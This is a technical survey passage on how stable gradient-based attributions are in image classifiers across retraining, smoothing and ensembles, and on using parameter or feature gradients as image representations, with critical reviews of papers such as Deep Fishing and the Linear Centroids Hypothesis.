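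For the two points on the triangular wave, the gradient changes from 1 to −1, a relative change of 2. The input changes by 0.007/0.505, or about 1.4%, so the input ratio is about 144. The logit changes by 0.003, so the output ratio is about 667. Multiplying the score by 10 would leave the input ratio at 144 but reduce the output ratio to 67, because the output measure uses the absolute change in the logits. This makes it hard to compare networks whose logits are scaled differently. The entry-by-entry division can also give undefined or very large values when an attribution is zero or close to it, as happens with gradient times input in black areas.

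Agarwal and colleagues tested seven methods on tables of loan applicants, defendants and census records, using 100 test points per dataset and 50 altered copies of each point. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable by the representation and output measures, outperforming the other methods by 12.7% on average. These datasets have far fewer inputs than an image has pixels, so the ranking may not hold for image classifiers.

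They included random attributions as a control. Constant attributions would also have been informative, because they don't change and so get a perfect score on all three measures. The gradient of a ResNet's top logit with respect to its pooled features also gets a perfect score, because it is the weight row of the predicted class and the measures only compare inputs with the same predicted class. Nielsen and colleagues require attributions to stay nearly the same under small input changes that don't affect the decision, and to change significantly when an attack changes the decision. The weight row generally meets both requirements, although it contains no information about the image beyond the prediction.

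Researchers still don't agree on how to define stability. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites one definition that requires similar explanations for similar inputs, and another that requires explanations to change little when unimportant features vary slightly. Applying the second requires knowing which features are unimportant, and using the attribution to decide would be circular. The paper also describes Pawlicki's tests of SHAP, which shuffled values, replaced them with the median, or added noise. Shuffling isn't a small change, so a method's stability in such a test may have little to do with the curvature of the score.

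### Networks trained again

Two networks can have nearly the same logits everywhere and very different pixel gradients. For example, adding a small triangular wave to a network's score can change the score by at most 0.01 while always changing its derivative by 1. Training the same architecture twice could also produce networks with similar logits but different gradients, because the loss depends on the outputs and not directly on the gradients.

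*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) compares networks trained with different random seeds, or with one example left out of the training data. Their predictions and attributions often differed. When two networks predict different classes for an image, their top-class gradients also differ because they are gradients of different logits. To separate this effect from other differences in the gradients, one can use only images for which the networks predict the same class, or take the gradient of the same class's logit in both networks.

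Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained text classifiers ten times each with different random seeds. On film reviews, a convolutional network had an average accuracy of 89.8%, with a standard deviation of only 0.79 percentage points. But across their models and datasets, 40% to 60% of the words or other units that mattered most differed between seeds. Their main measure was attention, the weights a model gives to its input words, but they saw similar patterns with gradients and with LIME. Similar accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee similar explanations, although image classifiers may be more or less consistent than these text classifiers.

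*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that the gradients of different image classifiers, including VGG-16, are almost perpendicular for most images. It compared different models rather than one architecture trained twice, so the result is weaker evidence about the effect of random seeds. Gradients that are almost perpendicular can still agree slightly. For an image with 150,000 values, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.003 in magnitude, so a similarity of 0.05 would be far above chance. A small step along one network's gradient would then change the other network's score 5% as much as an equally long step along that other network's own gradient.

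Training can change this angle. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes 16 pairs of small MNIST networks, eight trained to have parallel Jacobians and eight trained to have perpendicular ones. Attacks that fooled one network in a pair also fooled the other at a median rate of about 92% in the parallel pairs and about 17% in the perpendicular pairs. If all these networks recognise digits about equally well, the task alone does not determine how similar their gradients are.

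Pixel gradients are easy to compare between two networks because both receive the same pixels. Logits are also easy to compare, after subtracting each network's average logit, because each one belongs to a named class. Features and feature-map gradients are harder to compare because the order of the channels is arbitrary. Suppose one network has pooled features (3, 1) and the weight row (2, 0) for some class, and a second network is a copy with the two channels swapped, so it has features (1, 3) and the row (0, 2). Both networks give a logit of 6 and have identical pixel gradients, but the cosine similarity is 0.6 between their features and 0 between their gradients with respect to those features.

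To compare features from two networks, one must therefore match the channels first or fit a map from one network to the other, as Sattelberg and colleagues did for regions. One can also compute the similarity between every pair of images within each network and compare the two sets of similarities. At the pooled features, the similarity between two top-logit gradients depends only on the two predicted classes. Under neural collapse it is about $-1/(C-1)$ for any two different classes, so two collapsed networks that make the same predictions would have the same similarities. Feature gradients would then be as stable under retraining as the predictions. Ordinary features could be more or less stable, since they also contain differences between images within a class.

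### Smoothing, robust training and ensembles

Smoothing reduces the curvature. Averaging the triangular wave's gradient over noise much wider than 0.02 gives nearly zero, which correctly describes the score's behaviour over larger distances. SmoothGrad averages in this way. Dombrowski and colleagues instead replace every ReLU with

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(u) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta u}\right),$$

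which approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one for skip connections). In their bound, the maximum curvature is proportional to $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient's direction can turn. They prove that for a single ReLU unit the softplus gradient equals an average of the original gradient over a particular kind of noise. In deep networks, they found that both methods produced similar-looking maps, recovered the original map from a manipulated image, and were harder to attack directly. Softplus needs only one backward pass, compared with 10 to 50 for SmoothGrad.

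The disadvantage is that the smoothed map describes a different function from the original network. With $\beta = 0.8$, which Dombrowski and colleagues used in their attacks on the smoothed maps, softplus gives 0.87 at an input of 0, where a ReLU gives 0. They also observed that with small $\beta$, gradient maps became more like those of guided backpropagation, which failed the randomisation checks described earlier. Some of the added stability might therefore come from reduced sensitivity to what the network has learned. Running those checks on the smoothed maps would show whether this is so.

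Robust training keeps the prediction stable, and any benefit for the gradient is indirect. Lee and colleagues emphasise that a stable prediction and a stable gradient are different goals. Scaling the triangular wave down a hundredfold makes the score vary a hundred times less, but the gradient still changes sign at the same points. In the earlier ten-pixel example, the robust network meets both goals, because the small input changes it withstands also leave its gradient unchanged.

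Ensembles can reduce the differences between retrained networks. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* takes the most common prediction of several networks and abstains when the vote is too close. On seven datasets, ensembles of ten networks agreed with each other on every test point where none abstained, and in most cases they abstained on 1% to 5% of the test set. Their attributions were also more consistent than those of single networks. Madhyastha and Jain instead average the weights of a single network during training, which reduced the standard deviation of its performance across seeds by 72% on average. This is evidence of steadier accuracy, but their results also show that explanations can differ even when accuracy is steady.

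A simple model shows how much averaging gradients could help. Suppose each network's gradient is the sum of a part that all networks share and a part of its own, and that these individual parts all have the same length and are perpendicular to one another and to the shared part. If two single networks have a cosine similarity of $\rho$, then two separate ensembles of $M$ networks have average gradients with a similarity of

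$$\frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/M}.$$

For $\rho = 0.05$ this is 0.34 with ten networks and 0.84 with a hundred. Ten networks may therefore be enough to make the predictions consistent but not the pixel gradients. Averaging also removes what is specific to each network, which helps to describe the image but not to explain why one particular network made its prediction.

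## Gradient features that do not use the top class

The clustering experiment used the gradient of each image's top class score. Other researchers have built image representations from gradients without selecting the top class. Some use a fixed label or a loss that needs no label, and others differentiate all the outputs together. If these gradients group images by class, selecting the top class can't be the reason, although the network's outputs may still affect the gradient in other ways.

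### What a parameter gradient contains

Most of these methods differentiate with respect to the network's weights. Suppose a linear layer has the weight matrix $W$, input activations $a$ and output $y = Wa$, and let $s$ be any number computed from $y$. Then

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial W} = \delta\,a^{\top}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\partial s}{\partial y}.$$

If $a$ is (3, 1) and $\delta$ is (2, −1), the gradient has the rows (6, 2) and (−3, −1). Each row is $a$ multiplied by one entry of $\delta$, so the gradient contains both the layer's input activations and the sensitivity of $s$ to the layer's outputs.

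Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, use parameter gradients to measure how similar two images are to a network. For a single output $f$, they take a training step that raises $f(x)$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, and calculate how much the same step raises the output for another image $x'$:

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')}{\|\nabla_\theta f(x)\|^2}.$$

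They prove that if two images have the same gradient in a network without shared weights, they also have the same value for every activation that affects the output. Convolutional networks reuse their weights at every position, so in those networks equal gradients only require sums over positions to match.

For a network with many outputs, Charpiat and colleagues compare two images using the gradients of all the outputs and reduce the result to one number, so they don't choose a class. At the final linear layer, this number is the cosine similarity of the images' pooled features, because the derivative of each logit with respect to its own weight row is the feature vector. Any advantage over pooled features must therefore come from the weights of earlier layers.

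### A fixed label for every image

The idea of using parameter gradients as features is older than deep learning. Jaakkola and Haussler's Fisher kernel starts from a probability model $u_\theta$ of the data and represents an example $x$ by

$$\varphi(x) = \nabla_\theta \log u_\theta(x),$$

which describes how to change the model to make $x$ more probable. For a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $\mu$, the gradient with respect to $\mu$ is $x - \mu$. The kernel is the dot product of two such vectors, after a correction by the Fisher information matrix that people usually leave out. Fisher vectors, which apply this to small patches of an image, were among the best methods for image classification until convolutional networks overtook them in 2012.

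Gordo, Gaidon and Perronnin (2015), in *Deep Fishing*, adapted the idea to classifiers. A classifier models the class given the image, not the image itself, so they differentiate the training loss instead. This loss needs a label, which is unknown for a new image. They therefore give every image the same label vector, with $1/C$ for each of the $C$ classes:

$$E(x) = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_j \log p_j(x), \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \frac{1}{C}.$$

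Gordo and colleagues used AlexNet and VGG16, which end in three fully connected layers, numbered 6 to 8. The gradient for AlexNet's layer 7 has about 16 million entries, but comparing two images does not require computing them. The gradient is $\delta a^\top$, where $a$ is the vector of activations and $\delta$ the vector of sensitivities, so the dot product of two images' gradients is $(a \cdot a')(\delta \cdot \delta')$. Gordo and colleagues scale $a$ and $\delta$ to length 1, so the similarity is the product of two cosines. If the activations have a cosine of 0.8 and the sensitivities a cosine of 0.5, the similarity is 0.4.

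They extracted each representation from networks trained on ImageNet, then trained a support vector machine on it to recognise the 20 object categories of PASCAL VOC. The scores are mean average precision, which measures how well the classifier ranks images of a category above the rest.

| Representation | AlexNet, VOC 2007 | AlexNet, VOC 2012 | VGG16, VOC 2007 | VGG16, VOC 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
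| Class probabilities | 76.2 | 71.9 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| Layer 7 activations | 79.4 | 74.9 | 89.4 | 84.6 |
| Layer 6 and 7 activations, joined | 79.1 | 74.3 | 89.5 | 84.6 |
| Gradient for layer 6 | 80.2 | 75.1 | 89.3 | 84.6 |
| Gradient for layer 7 | 80.9 | 76.3 | 90.0 | 85.2 |
| Gradient for layer 8 | 79.7 | 75.0 | 88.2 | 83.4 |

The best gradient beats the best single layer by 1.4 to 1.5 points with AlexNet and by 0.6 with VGG16. Gordo and colleagues suggest that gradients help less when the network is better at telling classes apart. They say the results for layer 8 are weaker because it depends on the probabilities, which saturate.

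At layer 7, the sensitivity vector is the average of the final layer's weight rows, weighted by the class probabilities, minus their plain average, with a ReLU mask over the result. When the network is nearly certain of class $c$, the softmax puts almost all the weight on that class, and the vector is approximately the masked row $w_c - \bar w$. The method therefore approximately recovers the top-class gradient, even though it doesn't explicitly select the top class. Gordo and colleagues weaken this effect by using a softer version of the softmax.

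Part of the gain may also arise because the gradient method multiplies similarities, which lets the classifier use products of features. Joining two layers only adds their similarities, so multiplying the similarities of layers 6 and 7, without any gradient, would be a closer comparison.

### Gradients of all the outputs

Mu, Liang and Li (2020), in *Gradients as Features for Deep Representation Learning*, describe their features as gradients of a "task-specific loss", which suggests that the image's label is involved. Their formula instead uses the gradients of all the network's outputs. Let $h(x)$ be the pooled features, $\Omega$ the weights of a linear output layer, and $J(x)$ the matrix of derivatives of $h$ with respect to the parameters of the top convolutional layers. They compute the class scores as

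$$W_1\,h(x) + \Omega\,J(x)\,v,$$

where they train $W_1$ and $v$ on the new task. The vector $v$ has one entry per parameter. If fine-tuning changed the parameters by $v$, the second term would be approximately the resulting change in the outputs, so the model approximates fine-tuning while the network stays fixed.

The full matrix $J$ is too large to store for every image, but the model uses only the product $Jv$. This product is the derivative of $h$ as the parameters move in the direction $v$, and one can compute it during the ordinary forward pass. The method uses about twice as many linear operations as fine-tuning the same layers.

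Mu and colleagues first train $\Omega$ on labelled images from the new task, and labels also enter through $W_1$ and $v$. Test labels are never used, so they cannot leak. Comparing the results with trained and random output weights shows how much the labels in $\Omega$ matter. The networks are a BiGAN encoder trained on CIFAR-10 images without labels and a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The gradients come from the last convolutional layer or block, and they are the only features except in the last two rows.

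| Features | BiGAN, CIFAR-10 accuracy | ResNet-18, VOC 2007 mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 62.87 | 82.65 |
| Gradients, random network, random $\Omega$ | 23.09 | 15.63 |
| Gradients, trained network, random $\Omega$ | 70.28 | 80.74 |
| Gradients, trained network, trained $\Omega$ | 70.14 | 83.05 |
| Activations and gradients, trained $\Omega$ | 70.51 | 83.50 |
| Fine-tuning | 71.78 | 82.97 |

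On CIFAR-10, the gradients beat the activations by more than seven points, even though $\Omega$ was random and the network was trained without labels. This is strong evidence that gradients can contain class information that doesn't come from selecting a class. On VOC 2007, the gradients beat the activations only with trained output weights, by just 0.4 points.

The extra parameters in $v$ don't explain the gain on CIFAR-10. When Mu and colleagues added gradients from a random network to the activations, accuracy stayed at about 63%. But the gradients also contain the activations that enter the last convolutional layer, while the baseline has only the averaged output of that layer. A classifier trained on both sets of activations might recover some of the gain without gradients.

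Combining gradients with activations can also help when gradients alone are no better than activations. Using a ResNet-50 trained to solve jigsaw puzzles made from images, Mu and colleagues obtained 57.83 on VOC 2007 with activations, 57.73 with gradients and 61.70 with both.

### Losses that need no label

Self-supervised training replaces labels by a task that one can construct from the images themselves. Simoncini, Gidaris and colleagues (2024), in *No Train, all Gain*, take a network that has finished training and use the gradients of such losses as extra features. The weights stay fixed. They put a random linear layer on top of the network and use three losses:

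- A SimCLR loss, which compares 49 overlapping patches of the image. It is low when these patches have similar vectors and differ from a fixed set of patches from other images.
- A DINO loss, which compares the outputs of two random layers for different crops of the same image.
- A KL loss, which measures how far the softmax of the random layer's output is from a uniform distribution. It resembles the loss in *Deep Fishing*, but the outputs don't correspond to classes.

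They differentiate each loss with respect to the weights and biases of one linear layer in the last block of a vision transformer. In a ViT-B, whose embeddings have 768 entries, this layer has 590,592 parameters. They shrink the gradient to 768 entries by multiplying it by a random matrix of 1s and −1s. They scale the result to length 1, join it to the embedding, and reduce the combined vector to 768 entries with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the most variance.

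On Flowers102, a dataset of flower species, SimCLR gradients alone raised nearest-neighbour accuracy by 10.1% compared with the embeddings. The average gains over 11 datasets from joining gradients to embeddings were smaller. These are accuracies with a majority vote among 20 neighbours:

| Network | Embedding | With KL | With KL and DINO | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 79.9% | 80.6% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
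| DINO ViT-B/16 | 69.0% | 69.4% | 70.1% | 70.9% |
| DeiT ViT-B/16 | 65.3% | 66.3% | 68.1% | 70.1% |
| AugReg ViT-B/16 | 59.2% | 58.9% | 61.1% | 63.6% |

The first two networks learned without class labels, so neither their training nor the gradient could have supplied a class. Their gains are small, about two points, but they are better evidence of information in the gradient than the near-perfect clusters of top-class gradients.

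Some of the gain may come from the extra views of the image. The SimCLR loss uses 49 patches and the DINO loss 12 crops, while the KL loss uses only the unaltered image and gives the smallest gain. Comparing the results with the average embedding of the same patches would separate the effect of the gradient from that of the extra views.

Simoncini and colleagues also found smaller gains for networks trained on more data. For AugReg networks, the average gain was 4.4 points after training on ImageNet-1k and 2.9 points after training on the larger ImageNet-21k. The gradients sometimes lowered accuracy on individual datasets. With five labelled images per class, the ImageNet-21k network's accuracy on pet breeds fell from 53.3% to 51.0%.

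The gradients helped much more with labelling the parts of an image. In this task, each patch gets the label of similar patches from other images, and the score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. On VOC 2012, SimCLR gradients raised the score of DINO ViT-B/16 from 55.7 to 67.0 with about 10 million stored patches. KL gradients were at chance on this kind of task, although they are good at distinguishing whole images by class. The information in a gradient therefore depends heavily on the loss.

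### Centroids

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, differentiate with respect to features or pixels instead of parameters. For any part of a network, with input $a$ and outputs $f_1, \dots, f_m$, they define the centroid as the sum of the Jacobian's rows:

$$\mu(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_a f_i(a) = \nabla_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(a).$$

One backward pass from the sum of the outputs computes the centroid. It has the same size as the part's input, so it needs no further reduction and can replace the activations in existing tools.

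The name comes from the geometry of ReLU networks. For a single layer, a point $a$ lies in the linear region with the smallest $\|a - \mu\|^2 - \tau$, where $\mu$ is the region's centroid and $\tau$ is a constant for that region. Deeper networks subdivide these regions in the same way. Because of $\tau$, a centroid can lie outside its own region.

In the two-pixel edge detector from the section on pixel gradients, the centroids are:

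| Image | Top class | Pixel gradient of the top logit | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | edge | (2, −2) | (1, −1) |
| B | edge | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| C | plain | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |

Images A and C are in the same linear region, so they have the same centroid despite their different top classes. The centroid shows which pixel is brighter, but not whether the network detects an edge.

The hypothesis is that a network's features correspond to linear directions among its centroids, rather than among its activations, as is usually assumed. Walker and colleagues argue that later layers may not use a direction that is clearly visible in the activations. The centroid depends on how the network transforms its input, so they expect it to leave out what the network doesn't use.

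They first tested this on photographs of textures, using the fourth layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They computed centroids for images from two texture classes and plotted their first principal components. The two classes separated along different lines. This supports the hypothesis, but separating two classes at a time is an easy test, and the plots don't show whether activations would have done worse.

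For a more controlled test, they coloured the clothing images in FashionMNIST with ten colours and varied how strongly colour correlated with the class. They trained five networks at each of six levels of correlation, then trained linear probes to identify the colour. Probes on activations could identify the colour even when it was unrelated to the class, while probes on centroids could do so only to the extent that colour and class were related.

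Walker and colleagues conclude that centroids filter out irrelevant features, but the predicted class would pass the same test. When each of FashionMNIST's ten classes has its own colour, the class determines the colour. If half of the images have their class's colour and the rest have random ones, the class predicts the colour 55% of the time. If all the colours are random, it does so only 10% of the time. The centroids might therefore contain information about the class but none about the colour. Recolouring the test images would check this, because a probe that relies on the class would still predict the old colour.

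The third test used DINOv2 and DINOv3, vision transformers trained without labels. Walker and colleagues took activations and centroids from the last multilayer perceptron block and trained a sparse autoencoder on each. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and approximates each vector by a few of them, here between 8 and 64. They report three advantages for the centroid dictionaries on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes:

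- Linear probes on the dictionary features classified new images more accurately.
- More of the dictionary's features were active on new images.
- Directions in the DINOv2 dictionary had closer matches in the DINOv3 dictionary. For activations, many of the best matches had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4.

The accuracy advantage also appeared on ten dog breeds, which are harder to tell apart. Extracting the centroids took 8.7 seconds, and extracting the activations took 7.8. These results are the best evidence that centroids are useful as image representations, because the probes had to classify new images and the networks had no class outputs to select from.

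### What the sum of the logits misses

The claim that centroids reflect what a network uses is weaker when the outputs are logits. This is an inference from the definition, not a result from the paper. Adding a function $q(x)$ to all $C$ logits leaves every prediction unchanged but adds $C\,\nabla q$ to the centroid. In the edge detector, adding $10(x_1 + x_2)$ to both logits changes the centroids of A and B from (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to (21, 19) and (19, 21). Their cosine similarity rises from −1 to 0.995.

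The problem is worse for centroids than for the gradient of a single logit. The sum of the logits is $C$ times their average, and changing only the average does not change the softmax output. A two-class network with logits $s(x)$ and $-s(x)$ has a centroid of zero for every image, although $s$ determines all of its predictions. Including the softmax in the network doesn't help, because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero.

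Since ordinary training leaves the average logit nearly constant, the centroid of the logits is the gradient of a small and almost arbitrary combination of features. It can still contain information about the image through the earlier layers' masks. Mu and colleagues' results with random output weights show that such gradients can be useful.

The FashionMNIST test is open to this objection because Walker and colleagues computed its centroids from the two-layer classifier at the end of the network. The texture test is less open to it, since adding the same function to all of a hidden layer's outputs would normally change the predictions. The objection probably applies to the DINO test too, because the DINO transformers normalise their final features by subtracting the average over channels, which removes anything added equally to every channel just before that step.

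Two changes to the experiments would help. One could replace the plain sum by a sum with random signs, and if the dictionaries were equally good, the centroid's geometric meaning would not explain their advantage. For classifiers, one could add up the log probabilities instead of the logits:

$$\sum_j \nabla \log p_j = C\Big(\nabla \bar z - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j\Big),$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit. A common shift cancels from this sum. It is also $-C$ times the gradient of the loss in *Deep Fishing*, so the corrected centroid would use the same loss as Gordo and colleagues and differentiate it with respect to features instead of weights.

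*GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, uses centroids to monitor training. It proves that if one limits the size of the Jacobian and removes constant terms, the lowest loss requires the Jacobian at each training image to have the form $c\,x^\top$. Every row is then a multiple of the image, and the centroid is the image multiplied by the sum of the entries of $c$. With cross-entropy loss, however, that sum should be zero, because a component shared by all the logits would use up some of the permitted size without lowering the loss. At this optimum the centroid would be zero, while the gradient of the top logit would still be a multiple of the image.

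### Neighbours that share an error

Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, also compare images by their parameter gradients, but they use the true label because they want to explain mistakes. They differentiate the loss with respect to every convolutional weight, take absolute values and average them within each filter. For a ResNet-50, this reduces millions of derivatives to about 25,000 numbers. They then subtract each filter's mean over the validation images and divide by its standard deviation, so a high value means that the filter's gradient is unusually large for that image.

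The nearest neighbours of a misclassified image were mostly other errors involving the same two classes. For a Great Pyrenees that the network had labelled a kuvasz, the four closest images were either the same error or the reverse. Much of this follows from the loss. If the predicted class $a$ and the true class $t$ have nearly all the probability, the gradient of the loss is approximately

$$p_a\,(\nabla z_a - \nabla z_t).$$

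Swapping the two classes reverses the sign, which the absolute values remove. The true label has therefore helped select which gradients to compare, so the fact that neighbours share a pair of classes is weak evidence that the images have anything else in common.

Some of the neighbours shared more than their classes. Most of the beagles and basset hounds that the model confused were photographed from above or with their legs out of view, and leg length is a major difference between the breeds. When Levin and colleagues used only the early layers of a VGG-19, the neighbours had similar colours, while the deeper layers gave more abstract similarities.

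They also tested whether neighbouring images are misclassified for the same reason. They took one training step on a single misclassified image, changing at most 1% of the filters, and then checked its ten nearest neighbours in a separate set of misclassified images. Changing the filters with the highest values corrected more of these neighbours than changing random filters did. This links the gradients to the cause of an error, but a step that helps the network recognise one beagle may help with other beagles it has mistaken for basset hounds, whatever caused each mistake. Repeating the test on more distant images with the same true and predicted classes would show whether the nearest neighbours share anything beyond those classes.
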